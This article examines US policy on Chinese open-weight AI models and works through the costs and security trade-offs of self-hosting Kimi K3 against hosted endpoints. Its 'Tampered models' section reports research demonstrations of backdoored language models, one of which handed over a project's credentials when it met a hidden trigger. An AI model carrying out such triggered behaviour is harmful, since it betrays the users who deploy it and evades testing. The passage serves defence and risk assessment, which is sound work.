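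Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 in June is good evidence for that last argument. Customers lost the model overnight because of a letter they couldn't read or appeal, while users of an open-weight model could have carried on. French President Emmanuel Macron made a similar complaint at the G7 summit that month. He warned that if Washington could cut off access from one day to the next, it would hurt American AI companies as well as their foreign customers, Mondaq reports.

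The letter doesn't mention China, although Chinese models prompted the dispute. Most US officials don't object to American open-weight models. They worry that Chinese developers answer to a hostile government, copy American models and train on chips they should not have. General arguments for openness don't address those concerns.

Anthropic didn't sign the letter. In a July statement, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, favoured compulsory safety tests over a ban. He also rejected the letter's claim that openness helps people build safeguards. CBS News reported that he thought openness was at least as likely to hinder them. Anthropic wants measures to stop companies in authoritarian states from distilling American models.

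*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* argues that a policy based on unproven allegations of distillation would remove Anthropic's main open competitors while sparing weaker ones. It says companies should take complaints about stolen technology to the US International Trade Commission, which can examine the evidence and block imports of infringing products. Anthropic does stand to gain from such a policy, but the commission may not be able to help with distillation. It enforces existing rights such as patents, copyright and trade secrets, and it isn't clear that distillation infringes any of them.

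### Access conditional on testing

Both *Just Security* essays propose that the government test Chinese models rather than ban them outright, but they disagree about what should follow. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes the same tests for every capable model, American or Chinese, open or closed. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons and escape from human control. A model that passed could be sold in the United States, but could lose that permission if it later proved dangerous. The essay notes that China already requires developers to submit models to its internet regulator before offering them to the public there, so Beijing would have little basis for objecting to the principle.

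*Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes testing as a step towards restrictions on Chinese models. NIST, the US standards agency, would write voluntary standards covering resistance to manipulation, hidden backdoors and political bias. Cloud companies and large customers would adopt the standards first, and federal contracts could then make them compulsory. NIST's guidance on protecting sensitive government information became a condition of defence contracts in this way. Models that failed could later face an ICTS ban. The essay predicts that no Chinese model would come close to passing, since one DeepSeek model complied with all of CAISI's requests for help with hacking and online scams.

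The second essay is more specific about hosts and treats them as a main target for the standards. It says Microsoft is the only large cloud company to publicly claim it tested a particular Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft's documentation now says the company has not evaluated models it doesn't sell directly, and it leaves safety tests to the customer. A public standard would let customers compare hosts on more than price and speed. The essay estimates that $60 million a year would pay for a strong CAISI that regularly tests Chinese models.

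Open weights make part of this plan easier because CAISI can test a published model without the developer's help, as it did with GLM-5.2. But a test after publication can't stop the release, so a model that failed would disappear only from American hosts. To prevent publication, the government would have to test models beforehand, which would require the cooperation of developers in China. The first essay suggests that a neutral international agency might be better placed to do this.

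Political bias is also a poor reason to restrict hosts, because a ban based on what a model says about politics would raise the free-speech problem that Chan describes. Customers should still know that a model that denies the Tiananmen Square massacre is unreliable on Chinese history.

### The case against know-your-customer duties

The NSA, CISA and FBI gave one argument for identity checks in their September advisory. They say that Chinese companies extract data from American models through cloud companies and through resellers whose systems hide who the user is. If every reseller had to verify its customers, such campaigns would be harder to disguise. This mainly protects closed models, however, because anyone can copy an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 without a false identity.

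The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, argues against broad duties of this kind, relying mainly on evidence from banking. American banks must report every cash transaction above $10,000, with the customer's name, address and identity number. According to Cato, this system cost $59 billion in one year and produced 28 million reports but only 275 investigations by the tax authority, or about one for every 100,000 reports. These figures leave out investigations by other agencies and any crimes that the rules deterred, so they probably make the system look worse than it is.

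Cato thinks AI would be a harder case than cash because it has no equivalent of the $10,000 threshold. A member of a ransomware gang and someone protecting a rural hospital might send the same prompt to map a network. If the law punished companies for missing a dangerous customer, they would report every doubtful one, and the authorities couldn't examine all the reports. Criminals would lie about their plans or spread their work over several accounts and hosts, while honest customers would hand over sensitive details.

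Those details could become a target for thieves. A company's account of its security work may reveal unfixed flaws in its clients' systems, and a thief who stole thousands of such records would know which systems to attack. Researchers might also stop asking legitimate questions or move to models that no American company can monitor. Cato would rather try heavier penalties, better-funded enforcement and stronger basic security first.

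Cato's objections are strongest against rules that make customers explain their plans, and weaker against a simple identity check. A host that collected only customers' verified names would have no list of security flaws, but could still help the police after an attack. Cato accepts identity checks in one case, when a developer gives a few partners early access to its most capable system. Hosts of open-weight models are sometimes in a similar position in the days before a release, but not after the weights are public.

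## When is it better to run the model yourself?

Most customers of a model as large as Kimi K3 pay less to use a shared endpoint than they would to run their own copy. Self-hosting can be cheaper for an organisation that keeps its machines busy day and night, and it is the only option for work that has to continue without a network. A customer who self-hosts also has to do security work that a host would otherwise do or share.

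### The break-even formula

A rented server costs the same whether it is busy or idle, so the cost of each token depends on how much work the server gets:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost × 1,000,000 / (3,600 × tokens per second at full load × utilisation)

Utilisation is the server's actual output as a share of what it would produce at full load around the clock.

In November 2026, the GPU rental company Spheron ran Kimi K3.1 Pro on one server with eight B300s. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) reports 2,073 output tokens a second with 64 requests at once, at a cost of $6.65 per million output tokens. That implies a rental price of about $49.60 an hour:

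49.60 × 1,000,000 / (3,600 × 2,073 × 1) ≈ 6.65

At 10% utilisation, the cost rises to $66.50 per million output tokens. Moonshot charges $10 for the same model, so the server has to run at about 67% utilisation to break even.

The answer changes a great deal with the price of the server. This table keeps Spheron's measured speed and varies only the hourly cost:

| Price of eight B300s | Per hour | Cost per million output tokens at full load | Break-even against $10 |
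|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis's estimate for a very large cloud company | $18.08 | $2.42 | 24% |
| SemiAnalysis's estimate for ordinary rental | $24.00 | $3.22 | 32% |
| Spheron, 8 November | $49.60 | $6.65 | 67% |
| Spheron, 12 November | $53.92 | $7.22 | 72% |
| Fireworks' dedicated endpoint, April | $88.00 | $11.79 | Never |

Spheron's price for 12 November is for "spot" capacity, which the rental company can take back without notice. Spot prices also change quickly, and Spheron's price for H100s doubled in a single afternoon.

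By this calculation, a dedicated endpoint costs more per token than a shared one, even at full load. Fireworks' software may get more tokens out of the same chips than Spheron's test did, which would lower the cost per token. A customer with light use would need a reason other than token price to rent a dedicated endpoint.

A server also needs many requests at once to be economical, because batching lets them share each read of the model's weights. Openzeka (2026), which distributes NVIDIA's hardware in Turkey, tested K3 on one eight-GPU B300 server with short prompts and replies. The last column uses Spheron's price of $53.92 an hour.

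| Simultaneous requests | Output tokens per second, in total | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | $148 |
| 4 | 293 | $51 |
| 16 | 703 | $21 |
| 32 | 1,126 | $13 |
| 64 | 1,759 | $9 |

Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for K3, so this server becomes competitive when nearly 30 people are waiting for replies at once. One person using it all day without a break would get less than 6% of the total output that 64 simultaneous users would get.

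### Input tokens, staff and spare machines

Hosts charge for input as well, and coding agents send a lot of it. SemiAnalysis's median coding request has 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. According to vLLM (2026), a cache can supply more than 96% of the input in such sessions, so the request costs about 6.5 cents at Moonshot's prices for K3. SemiAnalysis measured 6,083 tokens a second on each B300. At that rate, eight B300s would handle about 1,230 of these requests an hour, for which Moonshot would charge about $79.

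The server breaks even at 30% utilisation if it costs $24 an hour, and at 68% if it costs $53.92. A small self-hoster may do worse, because SemiAnalysis used the best configuration it found and a single server's cache can overflow after a few long sessions. Hosts also charge the same rate for long conversations as for short ones. Kylon points out that Moonshot's price per token is flat up to a million tokens, while on a private server each long conversation leaves less memory for other users.

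These figures exclude the cost of staff and spare servers. Suppose an engineer costs $200,000 a year, or about $23 for every hour of the year, and the organisation keeps a second server in case the first fails. With each server at $24 an hour, the total is $71 an hour. Moonshot would charge about $75 for all the K3.1 Pro output that one server can generate in an hour. The break-even point therefore rises from 32% of one server's capacity to 95%.

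Larger operations spread these costs better. An organisation that needs ten servers could keep one spare and employ three engineers, and it would break even at about 45%. But a customer of that size can often negotiate a discount from a host, and a 20% discount would raise the break-even to 56%.

Buying hardware adds the risk that hosted prices will fall. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for K3 in July and $10 for K3.1 Pro in October, although the two models' files are the same size. By October, someone who had bought a server in August to beat the $15 price was saving money only if the server's cost per million output tokens was also below $10.

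Older GPUs are cheaper to rent, but they are so slow that each token costs more. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per dollar* lists the H200 at $1.22 an hour, about half the price of a GB300, but its cost per token is at least 20 times as high. Spheron cites a K3 deployment on 32 H100s that produced 14 tokens a second for four simultaneous users. At Spheron's price of $70.40 an hour for 32 H100s, a million output tokens would cost about $1,400.

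Self-hosting looks better in an earlier study, mostly because of the study's assumptions. In *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025) divided the price of the hardware by the monthly saving on a closed model's fees. A $2,000 graphics card running a small model paid for itself within about three months. For Kimi K2, which ran on $240,000 worth of A100s, this took between 9 and 69 months, depending on which closed model it replaced.

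The study assumes that the machines run at full capacity throughout working hours, and it leaves out staff costs. It suggests large models for organisations that process more than 50 million tokens a month. But at the GPT-5 prices it uses, 50 million tokens cost about $354, so the Kimi K2 hardware would take more than 50 years to pay for itself. The study also compares open models with closed ones, so part of the saving comes from switching to an open model, which a customer can also do through a host.

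### The capability lost on smaller hardware

An organisation can cut its hardware bill by choosing a smaller model. According to Tom's Hardware, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 52.6 in Mozilla's September 2026 report, 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on one GPU scored 40, 23 points below. If the top score belongs to a closed model, K3 was about three points behind it, so moving from K3 loses about 7 points with the one-server model and about 20 with the one-GPU model.

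Mozilla lists 64 or more accelerators for K3, so it evidently doesn't count K3 as a one-server model. But Spheron and Openzeka each ran a model of this size on one server with eight B300s. An organisation that can get such a server can avoid the 10-point loss, though it will have limited room for long conversations. "One GPU" also covers a wide range of hardware. Thinking Machines' Inkling-Small fits on a single B300, but it needs at least 180 gigabytes of memory, far more than any gaming card has.

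Short public tests can understate how much capability is lost by choosing a smaller model. In the figures that Pan and colleagues collected in 2025, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 73.9% on graduate-level science questions and the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 scored 76.6%. On a coding test, the smaller model was ahead by 19 points. A buyer who looked only at those results would see little reason to pay for the larger machine. Model size is likely to matter more in long, multi-step tasks than in sorting messages or extracting dates from forms, so an organisation should try both sizes on its own work before it buys anything.

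### Reasons other than cost

A dedicated endpoint provides some of the benefits of self-hosting without the need to run a server:

| Concern | What owned hardware offers | Does a dedicated endpoint give most of this? |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | No outside company handles the text | Only part |
| Speed | The owner decides how many people share the machine | Yes |
| Control over versions | The model changes only when the owner changes it | Yes |
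| Fine-tuning | Any change to the weights, and access to the model's internal calculations | Yes, except for internal access |
| Outages | No dependence on a host, but the owner has to make the repairs | Yes, if the customer pays for a second copy |
| Sudden withdrawal | The model keeps running | No |
| No network | The model keeps running | No |

**Privacy.** Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, calls flexible deployment a main advantage of open-weight models because a company can keep prompts on its own systems. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 this way to examine records of 17,000 attack events, according to AvePoint's *Are Open-Weight AI Models a Cybersecurity Threat?*. A dedicated endpoint avoids the risks of sharing a cache with other customers, but the host can normally still read the text. Retention terms and confidential computing reduce that exposure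 but don't remove it.

**Speed** alone is seldom a good reason to buy a server, because some shared endpoints are also fast. A server's speed depends partly on the serving program's settings, which someone has to choose to suit the traffic. On a dedicated endpoint, the host can do this. In Openzeka's test, speculative decoding nearly doubled the speed for one user, but with 64 users it cut the server's total output from 1,759 tokens a second to 717. Speed also depends on the chip. CoreWeave found that K3's performance on its dedicated service dropped sharply beyond 16 simultaneous requests on GB200s, while GB300s handled twice as many.

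**Versions.** A company may test a model on hundreds of its own cases before using it to classify documents. Entrepreneur's *Nvidia's Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything* argues that the company has to repeat those tests if the supplier updates the model. Downloaded weights stay the same, although new serving software or settings can still change the output. A customer of a dedicated endpoint can choose the weights but may have to accept the host's software updates.

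Hosts such as Fireworks already fine-tune and serve custom models, but running the model yourself also lets you look inside it while it runs. IBM's *A new way of debugging open-weight models* describes vLLM-Hook, a tool that traces a wrong answer to particular connections in the model and can then correct them. IBM gives the hypothetical example of a bank whose assistant recommends a rival's product 1% of the time. The bank could also try to fix this with further training, which a host can do.

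**Outages.** One failed GPU can stop the whole service, because each GPU holds different experts. If each GPU had a 0.5% chance of failing in a given week, the chance of at least one failure would be about 4% with eight GPUs and about 15% with 32. After a failure, the owner has to repair the machine and reload 1.56 terabytes of weights. A shared-endpoint customer can switch to another host within minutes. Self-hosters can do the same if they keep a backup account with a host and are allowed to send their data there.

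A downloaded copy keeps working even if the developer withdraws the model. A dedicated endpoint doesn't give this protection, because the host can end the service and a government can order it to. A hosted customer can get some protection cheaply by downloading and storing the files, but would still need to find hardware in an emergency, when others might be looking for it too. Self-hosting doesn't help if a law forbids the organisation itself to use the model.

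Running the model on local hardware is the only option where there is no reliable connection to a host, as may be the case on a ship, at a remote mine or in a classified system. That hardware may only be able to fit a small model.

### The security work that moves to the self-hoster

A company that runs an open-weight model may have to supply the filters and monitoring that usually come with a closed one (Help Net Security, *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*). Microsoft and NVIDIA wrote a joint paper on using open-weight models safely, which Scovetta (2026) announced in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*.

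The paper advises companies to establish where a model came from before they test how it behaves. It recommends cryptographic signatures, which let a company confirm that its files match the ones the developer published. If a model has no signature, the company should record that as an open risk. DoorDash's hash checks do part of this job, but they depend on getting the correct hash from a trustworthy source.

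The file format also matters. Developers have often distributed models as Pickle files, which can run code when someone loads them. Researchers at the security company F5 Labs warn that the download site's scans don't guarantee that files are safe. Umans notes that K3's weights come in safetensors, a format that holds only data. But the commands Openzeka used to start K3 let the server run code supplied with the model, so a self-hoster has to check that code too.

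Fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its refusals without affecting its performance on ordinary tasks. Microsoft and NVIDIA therefore recommend safeguards around the model, including filters on prompts and replies, limits on who can use it and how much, and human review. These safeguards are also quicker to update than the weights when a new threat appears.

Self-hosters can't rely on developers to have tested for the risks of open release. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of its criteria for evaluating such models, and most met none. Free tools now make some of this testing easier. NVIDIA's Model Risk Bench, released on 1 December, includes tests and further training to correct the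 weaknesses they find. It uses the list of risks from the October paper, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*.

After deployment, the organisation has to watch for newly reported flaws, new forms of misuse and changes to the site that distributes the model. It also has to patch the operating system, the serving program and the drivers. Attackers also read security notices, so the paper urges companies to act promptly.

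With a dedicated endpoint, the host does much of the patching and checks the models in its own catalogue. The customer is often still responsible for filters and for testing the model on its own work. According to Cooley, many hosted services promise to cover certain claims against their customers, such as claims that output infringes copyright, but a self-hoster may have no such promise.

### Tampered models

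A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery put one into a small Qwen model. When the altered model was used in a coding tool, the trigger caused it to hand over a project's credentials. The researchers warned that if someone did this to a model in use, "almost nothing you run today would notice". Separately, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters.

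A model altered to respond to a hidden trigger can still answer every typical test request correctly. Testers who don't know the trigger are unlikely to include it by chance, so more tests of the same kind add little assurance. Microsoft has developed a scanner that looks for hidden triggers in open-weight models (CSO Online, *Microsoft develops a new scanner to detect hidden backdoors in LLMs*, 2026), but a clean scan can't prove that a model has none.

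Signatures can reveal that someone altered a model after its developer published it, but a model that already contained a backdoor at publication would still carry a valid signature. An organisation can limit the damage from either kind of backdoor by keeping passwords out of the model's reach and requiring a person to approve risky actions. Customers of hosted models face the same danger and depend on the host to check the files. Both backdoors were researchers' demonstrations, which show that the attack is possible but not how common it is.

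### Servers left open to the internet

A simpler problem is that some self-hosters let anyone on the internet use their server. *Silent Brothers* describes a survey by SentinelOne and the internet-scanning company Censys of servers running Ollama, a popular program for using open-weight models on one's own computer. Data from Censys and a similar service, Shodan, showed about 25,000 to 30,000 exposed Ollama servers on 11 May 2026.

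A stranger who finds such a server can use its computing power without paying. If the model can operate other software through tool calls, the stranger may also be able to run commands or reach private data. SC Media reports that 48% of the exposed servers in the SentinelOne survey supported tool calls. Ollama users mostly run small models, so the survey is weak evidence about companies with a K3 cluster, but it does show how often people skip basic precautions when no host handles them. Spheron instructs K3 customers to accept requests only from their own internet address.

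### Four users

Suppose a start-up's application writes 100 million tokens a month and reads 300 million, most of them on a few busy days. At Moonshot's prices for K3.1 Pro, it would pay $1,600 a month without a caching discount. One B300 server at $53.92 an hour would cost about $39,000 a month. Renting a server only for busy periods would be awkward, because Spheron estimates that it takes about 50 minutes to get K3 running on a new H100 cluster. The start-up should use a shared endpoint, test a second host in advance and have its engineers work on the product.

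A hospital that wants to summarise letters and patient notes has a stronger reason to keep text in its own building. It probably doesn't need K3 for that. In 2025, Pan and colleagues put the cost of hardware for gpt-oss-120B at $30,000. The hospital could test such a model on a few hundred old records for which its doctors have already agreed on correct summaries. If the model does well, owned hardware is a reasonable choice, provided that doctors check the output and the hospital has staff to secure the server. A neglected server may be less private than a well-run host. A hospital without those staff, or with tasks that need a stronger model, would do better with a dedicated endpoint and a strict contract on storage, location and liability.

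A large firm whose volume stays steady through nights and weekends has the best financial case for running the model itself. A firm with 2,000 engineers whose coding agents each send 20 requests an hour, eight hours a day, would need 33 servers for the daytime peak at SemiAnalysis's speeds. At $24 an hour each, the servers would cost about $580,000 a month, while Moonshot would charge about $450,000 for the same work on K3. If overnight jobs doubled the number of requests without raising the peak, Moonshot's bill would rise to about $900,000 and the server cost would stay the same. After paying six engineers a total of $100,000 a month, the firm would save roughly $220,000 a month by running the model itself, but a 25% discount from the host would eliminate that saving.

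Such a firm could run enough servers for the work that continues day and night, and send the daytime peaks to a host. It should also count the saving from self-hosting separately from the saving from leaving closed models. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that the bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% when it moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models. A firm can get much of a saving like that from a shared endpoint, without buying GPUs. A shared endpoint is also easier to start with, since many companies still struggle to get open models into regular use (Carey, 2026, *Mozilla Report*).

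A government on a closed network has to run the model itself, because no outside host can reach the system, so cost hardly affects the decision. Grogan argues that a government with its own copy of the weights doesn't depend on a supplier's policies or finances, and that argument is strongest here. The government has to buy spare machines because it can't fall back on a host, and its staff have to check every new model and security patch before moving it onto the network. Isolation makes it hard for a tampered model to send secrets out, but the model could still give false answers when its input contains the trigger. The model's origin therefore matters more than a few points on a benchmark, and a US agency might reasonably choose Amazon's Ergo over the somewhat stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro.
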